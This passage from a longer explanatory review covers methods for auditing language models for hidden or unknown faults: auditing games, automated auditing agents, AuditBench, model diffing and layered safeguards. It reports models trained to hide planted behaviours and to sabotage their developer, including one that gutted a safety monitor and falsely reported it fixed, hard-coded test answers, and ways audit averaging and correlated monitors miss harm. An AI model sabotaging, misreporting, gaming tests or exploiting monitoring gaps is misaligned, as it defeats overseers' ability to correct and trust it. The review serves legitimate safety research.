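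About 450 of the 4.5 million texts in the main training collection described errors in reward models. Once a team had found some of these texts, it could get the whole list by searching for more or by asking the model.

Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many features. Auditors interpret each feature by reading the training texts that activate it most. Team 1's researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through almost 200 of the most active features, and found one that responded to the fictional documents. Team 2 first catalogued odd behaviours in conversation and needed more steps to find a similar feature.

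Team 3 wrote the start of the model's answer, phrased as the model's private note about what not to mention, and sampled hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team search terms. However, the team had found the documents slightly earlier through a fictional name that recurred in them, an unintended result of how the researchers had produced the texts.

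Team 4 identified less than 15% of the planted behaviours. It noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but it could not rule out that someone had trained each odd behaviour directly. The training data would have helped it do so. However, Team 4's researchers also came from outside Anthropic, and the teams differed in size and background, so access may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a shorter account of the game, advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. It adds that there may be no small set of documents that fully explains a real fault.

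### The same evidence with hindsight

After the game, Marks and colleagues studied eight auditing techniques, this time knowing the answer. An ordinary search for training texts similar in meaning to Team 1's sentence ranked one of the fictional documents 20th. This search did not use the audited model, which weakens the case that Team 1 needed to look inside it. The autoencoder still had an advantage with other starting points. When the researchers started from a recipe with unexpected chocolate, text search generally failed, but the autoencoder led them to the documents about reward models.

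Searching for "Python" and "CamelCase" also worked, because one of the fictional errors was about how programmers name variables. An auditor who didn't already know about that error would have little reason to try that combination. Marks and colleagues therefore describe data searches as effective "assuming an auditor knows what to look for".

In the game, Team 3 had the model generate text from an empty prompt. A few of the long outputs briefly mentioned the reward model errors, but the team did not notice. In the later study, the researchers found revealing passages in 2.4% of such outputs. They knew which passages mattered, whereas Team 3 had also seen many oddities that turned out to be irrelevant. For example, some auditors searched for coded messages in the atomic numbers and population figures that the model kept inserting into its answers.

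### Automated auditors

Human auditors cannot replay an auditing game once they know the answer, and there are too few of them to audit every new model thoroughly. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) introduced three AI agents to do this auditing.

The first agent investigates a model with much the same tools as the human teams. It solved the game of Marks and colleagues in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. If runs were independent, 20 of them would include at least one correct answer about 94% of the time, but an auditor would still have to work out which reports were right. Anthropic used this game while developing the agent, so the 13% and 42% figures may be too high.

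The second agent needs a researcher to describe a behaviour before it can build a test for it. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and looks for anything concerning. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but it produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

### AuditBench

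*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended such tests to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These included constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers taught each behaviour through either documents describing it or example conversations. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

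An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted up to ten guesses. A run counted as a success if a judge model found the planted behaviour among the guesses. In the results that Sheshadri and colleagues published in March 2026, the agent succeeded in about 37% of runs with conversation alone. The table uses a later version of the paper.

| Tool available in addition to conversation | Success rate |
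|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with openings written by a second model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answers for it, with openings written by a second model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these techniques, with the agent writing its own prompts | About 35% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
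| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools did not require the agent to guess the right situation in advance. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which an agent would miss if it never mentioned Anthropic. But when the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because such users had appeared in its training. The agent then compared how the model treated researchers from different companies. The agent identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 15 of 16 on another.

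Agents often failed to use good evidence. They never used the plain-text technique in two thirds of the runs where it was available, and when they could write the start of the model's answers, they often chose words that the model would probably have produced anyway. A second model did better, largely because it automatically generated many varied inputs.

Other evidence distracted the agents from the unnamed hazard. Models altered to be more honest often gave false confessions, which the agents pursued. Petri's starting instructions mostly concerned sabotage and other dramatic situations involving known hazards. Agents that read its summaries asked the target model about a third as many questions of their own, and half of these agents tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

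Agents sometimes guessed wrong even when they had relevant evidence. One model made its programs appear to work by storing the expected test answers in the code. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to programming contests, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more cheerful as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but agents still reported it as sycophancy.

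The results also depended on the training method. On one group of models trained on documents, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs. On models trained on conversations and with the stronger method for preventing confessions, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor of a new model would not know which group the model resembled.

Allowing ten guesses is also lenient, because a successful run may include nine wrong guesses that a developer would have to investigate. All 56 models had a planted fault, so the success rates do not measure how often the agent would report a fault in a model that has none.

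### Models trained to sabotage their developer

Before releasing a model, Anthropic has a person work with an automated agent to audit it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried a lighter version of this audit on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it. When one saboteur had to repair a crashing safety monitor, it emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious phrases and reported that the service was fixed.

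The agent generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, scored them and wrote a report on each model. A human auditor then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs and classified all of them correctly. The auditor put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the other two models.

The agent's reports and average scores alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts almost every time, but averaging the scores hid this evidence. If 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is 2.08, close to a harmless model's 2. The two harmless models in this test also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made a small rise even harder to see.

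The agent also scored each transcript for unprompted bizarre behaviour. The human auditor found many incriminating examples by reading the transcripts that scored highest, while the average score for sabotaging Anthropic did not distinguish two of the saboteurs from the harmless models. A score for bizarre behaviour is promising for finding new hazards because it requires only a sense of what is normal. However, this comparison does not show that general scores work better than specific ones, because the auditor also found evidence in transcripts with high scores for specific kinds of misbehaviour. Much of the benefit therefore came from reading extreme cases instead of looking at averages.

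A general score also misses harm that looks normal. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a model which deliberately does slightly poor work would be much harder to catch, since each failure would resemble an honest mistake. One of their sabotaging models also reasoned about whether a request was a test, and that behaving well might earn it more freedom. If a model always recognised tests and behaved well during them, those transcripts would contain nothing bizarre to score.

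The auditor also had the advantage of knowing that the possible fault was sabotage, whereas the teams in the 2025 game had been told only to look for concerning behaviour.

### Comparing two models

Auditors can also look for whatever has changed between an old model and a new one, an approach called model diffing. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. Another language model described how each pair of answers differed, and they grouped similar descriptions and turned each group into a hypothesis. They then tested the hypotheses on 500 further prompts, measuring how often the behaviour appeared (frequency) and how often the hypothesis picked the right model when it did (accuracy).

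One test compared an ordinary model with a copy trained on risky financial advice, which can cause emergent misalignment. Without being told what to look for, the method produced the hypothesis that the copy gave "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice. This hypothesis was 100% accurate but applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts, or about 17 of the 500. A similar comparison with enough prompts might therefore have exposed emergent misalignment before it had a name.

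The method failed on a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. The prompts rarely gave the model a reason to reveal this assumption, so its answers contained almost no evidence of it. The method did find that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables in 13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%, a change that nobody had planted or documented.

Testing on fresh prompts matters because some differences between two sets of answers arise by chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) has a model propose a difference from about 20 pairs of answers, then tests it statistically on fresh prompts.

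Comparing the internal activity of two models can reveal differences that their answers do not. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a tool to split the activity of two models into shared features and features found in only one. It found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in a Qwen model and one for American exceptionalism in a Llama model. Strengthening or weakening the Qwen feature changed how the model answered politically sensitive questions. In an artificial test with known differences, the tool found more of them than earlier versions did but usually produced more false positives.

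*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applied two other comparison methods to AuditBench. One keeps only the main direction in which training changed a model's weights. It greatly improved results for models trained on documents but barely helped with those trained on conversations.

All these methods need a second model that does not have the same fault. If the hospital compared its new robot with the previous one, it would learn how they differ in speed and route, but not that both carry bacteria on their wheels.

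### Failures that nobody planted

In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search of six openly available models for failures that had arisen on their own. The search found over 1,300 patterns of behaviour. One model replied in Russian to an English question about a moral dilemma. Another, asked for a ritual between friends, gave instructions for self-harm. Some behaviours appeared in only 1% of responses to a prompt.

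The search could find unexpected prompts, but it looked for broad types of harm chosen in advance, and a judge model scored each response against detailed written questions. People had to correct these questions repeatedly. For example, an early version counted putting ice on the skin as self-harm.

Searching for the prompt that triggers a behaviour takes a lot of computation. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, avoid this search by measuring how easily a model learns the suspected behaviour. They train the model on blatant examples of it but update only a random share p of the trainable parameters, the numbers that training can adjust. They then calculate

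R = (strength of the behaviour after training a share p) / (strength after training all the parameters)

A model with a hidden tendency should need fewer parameters to display it, so R should be higher. Chowdhury and colleagues had found prompts that made a Qwen model claim to have run code when it had not, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With p at 5%, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0 for the other two behaviours.

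The method also distinguished five models with planted faults from sound versions, after ten ways of tricking the models into revealing the faults had failed. Auditors need examples of the behaviour they suspect, but they don't need to know when it occurs. The examples don't have to match the behaviour exactly. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, examples that dismissed a company's internal safety checks were close enough. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a behaviour or wrongly reports one.

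A search can start from people's reactions instead of a suspected behaviour. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), from OpenAI, used AI judges to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened. Without a list of expected failures, the judges worked out what the model might have done wrong and grouped similar cases. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, the model wrote a spreadsheet command that deleted entire rows when the user may have wanted to clear only some cells. The user's complaint about the lost data revealed the mistake.

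This kind of search finds harm only after it has happened, and only if the conversation contains some sign of it. Sheahan reports that the judges also noticed problems the users seemed to have missed, but the search still began with a change of mood. Harm to other people is harder to find. In one case, a user asked for help with a message that begged someone for a gift card, possibly as part of a scam. The judges found it because they mistook the pleas for the user's own distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". Similarly, a hospital that reviewed only the robot's exchanges with staff would learn about late deliveries but not about infected patients.

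### Planted behaviours and new hazards

Someone had to think of each behaviour planted in these tests, so success on them may overstate how well audits would find a hazard nobody has thought of. Flattery and self-promotion were among the easiest behaviours to find in AuditBench. They appear in ordinary answers, and they are familiar enough that an agent may well include them among its ten guesses. An unfamiliar fault that appears only in rare situations would probably be harder to find.

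Planting a behaviour may also leave unusually clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model, whereas a fault that develops throughout training may be more diffuse. But researchers trained many of these models to keep their behaviour secret, and a real fault that a model does not hide could be easier to find.

Audits have found behaviour that nobody planted. For example, Anthropic's third agent drew attention to what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state in Claude 4 models. These discoveries are better evidence about new hazards than discoveries of planted faults, but no one can calculate a success rate without knowing how many behaviours the audits missed.

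## Whether any method or combination can do without hazard knowledge

Several oversight methods need no list of hazards, and some do not even need a person who could recognise a hazard. But most of these methods would let the hospital robot carry bacteria from ward to ward. Better engineering probably cannot fully solve this problem, because any method that catches completely new hazards must also avoid many harmless situations.

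### Two hospitals that look the same

Imagine two hospitals that the robot cannot tell apart. In one, the film on its wheels contains dangerous bacteria. In the other, the film is harmless. The argument has four steps:

1. What a method does depends only on its observations, its labels and the assumptions its designers built in.
2. If a hazard is wholly new, nobody has labelled it and no built-in assumption picks it out.
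3. The method therefore receives the same inputs whether the film is dangerous or harmless.
4. So the robot enters the next ward in both hospitals or stays out in both.

Acting at random does not help. If the robot stays out with probability a, it causes harm in the first hospital with probability 1 − a and raises a false alarm in the second with probability a. These two probabilities always add up to 1.

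Suppose the robot meets 1,000 kinds of unfamiliar situation, 10 of them harmful, and it can't measure anything that distinguishes the harmful kinds from the rest. To avoid 8 of the 10 on average, it must avoid 800 kinds, of which 792 are harmless. Unless the robot avoids every unfamiliar situation, it needs a rule for choosing which ones to avoid, and any such rule is a guess about where the hazards are.

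The argument is valid, but its second step is hard to satisfy, because a built-in assumption may cover a hazard that is new to the overseer. For example, a robot that stops in unfamiliar surroundings may stop at its first staircase even if nobody has thought of stairs. The argument therefore shows that protection requires some assumptions, but not that it requires a list of hazards. Its practical importance depends on how many real hazards no reasonable assumption would cover.

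### Resemblance, general knowledge and early warnings

Many new hazards resemble known ones. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 unfamiliar situations share a feature with a known hazard, and 8 of the 10 harmful situations are among them. If the robot avoids those 100, it avoids 8 harmful situations with 92 false alarms instead of 792.

A method can do without knowledge of a particular hazard only if it measures a feature that the hazard shares with cases the method already covers. The ReQueST agent could learn to avoid falling without recordings of falls, because being close to the edge was a visible warning. Azure's guard model caught none of the unsafe finance examples, because money laundering has little in common with the harms on its list.

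An AI model may also know about a hazard that its overseer does not. A language model could work out from general facts about infection that the robot's wheels are dangerous, even if it had never read about hospital robots. The film would then not be a wholly new hazard, because the model could identify it from knowledge of infection and the assumption that illness is bad. This objection is strong for hazards that follow from existing science, and it should become stronger as models improve.

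However, the model has to apply its knowledge without being told where to look. The large vision-language model that Choi and colleagues tested on robot tasks usually failed to identify the specific hazard. General knowledge also helps less when the relevant science does not exist yet, as with emergent misalignment before researchers discovered it.

Small harms can give warning of larger ones. The two hospitals look alike only until patients fall ill, and a few infections may come before a large outbreak. If there are 20 early infections and staff have an independent 5% chance of tracing each one to the robot, the chance that they trace at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. But some harms have no smaller version, such as a heavy robot falling down the stairs onto someone. People can also fail to act on a warning, as OpenAI's staff failed to do before the attack on Hugging Face.

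### When a machine can learn to detect novelty

Stopping in unfamiliar situations is among the most general rules of caution, so it matters whether a machine can learn to recognise them. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study this question mathematically. Their detector trains only on ordinary inputs and then faces a mixture of ordinary and new ones. In the simplest case, its error rate is

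R = (1 − α) × (share of ordinary inputs flagged) + α × (share of new inputs missed)

where α is the proportion of new inputs. Detection is learnable if some algorithm gets ever closer to the best possible error rate as it receives more ordinary examples, whatever new inputs it later encounters.

Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this if the new inputs may be anything at all. If new inputs look exactly like ordinary ones, the best detector flags nothing when α is below one half and everything when α is above one half. The ordinary examples are the same in both cases, so an algorithm cannot use them to choose the right detector.

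Fang and colleagues prove that, even when overlap is ruled out, standard neural networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They also find that a lack of overlap is not enough, but prove that detection is learnable if every new input is more than some known distance τ from all ordinary inputs. In effect, their detector accepts an input only if it is within τ of a training example. It never misses a new input, and its false alarms become rarer with more training examples.

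Suppose a robot has driven through corridors 2.0, 2.3 and 2.9 metres wide, and accepts any width within τ = 0.4 metres of one of these. It accepts widths from 1.6 to 3.3 metres, but stops at a corridor 3.5 metres wide even if such corridors are ordinary. Describing each situation with more measurements requires many more examples. One measurement divided into ten steps gives 10 cells to cover, while ten measurements divided the same way give 10 billion.

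Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data have helpful properties such as this separation. But the separation is an assumption, and it concerns novelty rather than harm. Contaminated wheels look the same as clean ones in a camera image, so neither paper offers a way to detect the bacteria from the image.

### What behaviour reveals about preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system cannot infer what people want from their behaviour alone, so designers cannot rely on such inference to avoid making assumptions about harm. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where the reward function R represents what the person wants and the planner p turns those wants into actions, including any mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

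For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The porters who push trolleys between wards without cleaning the wheels may want patients to stay well but not know about the bacteria, they may not care about infections, or, in principle, they may want to spread infections and be good at it. All three explanations predict the same routes. Watching the porters for longer would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what they would do in every situation.

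Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the common remedy of preferring the simplest explanation fails here. Reversing both the wants and the planning in an explanation gives a person who wants the opposite and always plans badly, which predicts the same behaviour and takes hardly any longer to describe. An even simpler explanation is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, while a realistic account of human wants and biases is more complex. This part of the argument is only partly formal, because the simplicity of an explanation depends on the language used to describe it.

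Designers must therefore add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as which actions are mistakes. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Supplying some of them may not be difficult, but the system cannot learn them from behaviour alone. This matters for new hazards. The bacteria are a hazard only if people would object once they understood, and the porters have never been in a situation that would show whether they would.

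### The assumptions behind each method

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes the assumptions behind several ways of training advanced AI. Human feedback requires raters who recognise good performance, and debate requires that truths be easier to argue for than falsehoods. Methods that seem to need no hazard knowledge also make assumptions. The table lists these assumptions, with an example of what goes wrong when each one fails.

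| Method | What it assumes | Harm it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping when a world model is unsure, as in UNISafe | A feature space in which dangerous situations look unlike the training data | Contaminated wheels in a familiar ward |
| Relative reachability | A suitable baseline, and a description of the world that includes whatever might be damaged | Infection, if the description leaves out bacteria |
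| Attainable utility preservation | Auxiliary goals that damage would affect | Toxic waste that affects none of the goals |
| Calibrated Collective Oversight | A harmless baseline and someone who notices harm | Infections that nobody traces to the robot |
| Inverse reward design | Hazards that were absent when designers tested the reward | Skipping a wheel wash that was present during the test |
| Pessimism about unprecedented events | Harm of a kind that has never happened before | Something harmful that porters already do |
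| Asking a mentor | A mentor who acts safely | Harm that the mentor also causes |
| Failure detectors trained on successful runs | Harm that interferes with the task | Clean linen delivered on contaminated wheels |
| Comparing two models | An older model without the same fault | A fault in both models |
| Searching for unhappy users | A user who reacts to the harm | Harm to someone outside the conversation |

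Most of these assumptions take far less work than listing hazards. A designer who chooses a good baseline does not have to consider vases, crates and hoses separately. The methods also have different gaps, which is a reason to combine them.

### What a second layer adds

A combination of methods is also a method, so the argument about the two hospitals still applies to it. But fewer hazards will fall outside all of its assumptions. For example, adding infection records to the robot's camera and novelty detector will make the two hospitals look different after patients fall ill.

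The benefit of a second layer depends on whether it misses the same hazards as the first. Dung and Mai calculate that ten layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one of every ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed together. They also compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of the conditions under which they might fail.

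The correlation φ measures how far misses coincide. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if two equally good layers always miss the same hazards. If each layer misses a share p, then

share missed by both = p² + φp(1 − p)

With p = 10%, the result is:

| Correlation φ | Missed by both layers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.43 | 4.9% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

New hazards can cause a high correlation even if the layers work in completely different ways. Take the hospital safeguards that missed 99 of the robot's 1,000 hazardous encounters: 9 of the 900 with known hazards and 90 of the 100 with new ones. Now add an equally good layer whose misses are independent within each group. Together, the two miss

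900 × 0.01² + 100 × 0.9² ≈ 0.1 + 81

encounters. Multiplying the overall miss rates would have predicted only about 10. The second layer almost eliminates misses on known hazards, but 81 of the 90 misses on new ones remain. Both layers do badly on the same group, so the correlation between their misses is about 0.8. Even ten such layers would miss about 35 new hazards.

### Separate programmers who made the same mistakes

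Engineers have long tried to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to determine when to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on another million.

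Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of tests. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if their failures had been independent. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results when the computer's limited precision mattered. Others forgot one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attribute both errors to gaps in the programmers' understanding rather than to the specification.

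In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still helped, since a single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote of three failed 131 times, and about 68% of the possible trios never failed. Correlated layers can therefore be worth having, although multiplying their failure rates greatly overstates their safety.

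Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish independence when failures must be extremely rare. To be 95% confident that two layers both miss fewer than one hazardous encounter in a million, an operator would need about three million such encounters in which at least one layer caught the hazard.

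### Language models that miss the same things

Developers sometimes use language models from different companies to check each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

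These results do not show how often a whole panel fails at once. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven model families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

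k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At this correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. Some of these items were ambiguous enough that people disagreed on them too, so the figures may not carry over exactly to hazards.

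Other tasks give similar results. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different models' errors in estimating quantities had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models gave the correct answer to 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the vote often failed to select that answer.

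*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about layered safeguards. It tested safeguards that examine an AI agent's commands before they run, using 560 commands that should be blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the commands. Together they missed 5.2%, almost five times the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. A set of 174 fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% on its own but only 1.3% when combined with one of these judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

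The rules probably complemented the judge because they worked differently, though Yang's data were too limited to establish independence. A layer that works differently still needs the relevant knowledge. The rules missed 52.9% of commands in areas they did not target, such as cloud systems. Adding rules for cloud systems reduced their overall misses by about a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. People had labelled all the commands in advance, and no attacker was trying to get past the safeguards, so the rules and the judge could miss the same commands more often when hazards are new or attackers are determined.

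By the same reasoning, the hospital would probably gain less from a second nurse watching the robot's camera than from someone who compares infection rates between wards. That person could notice an outbreak without suspecting the robot, though only after patients had fallen ill.
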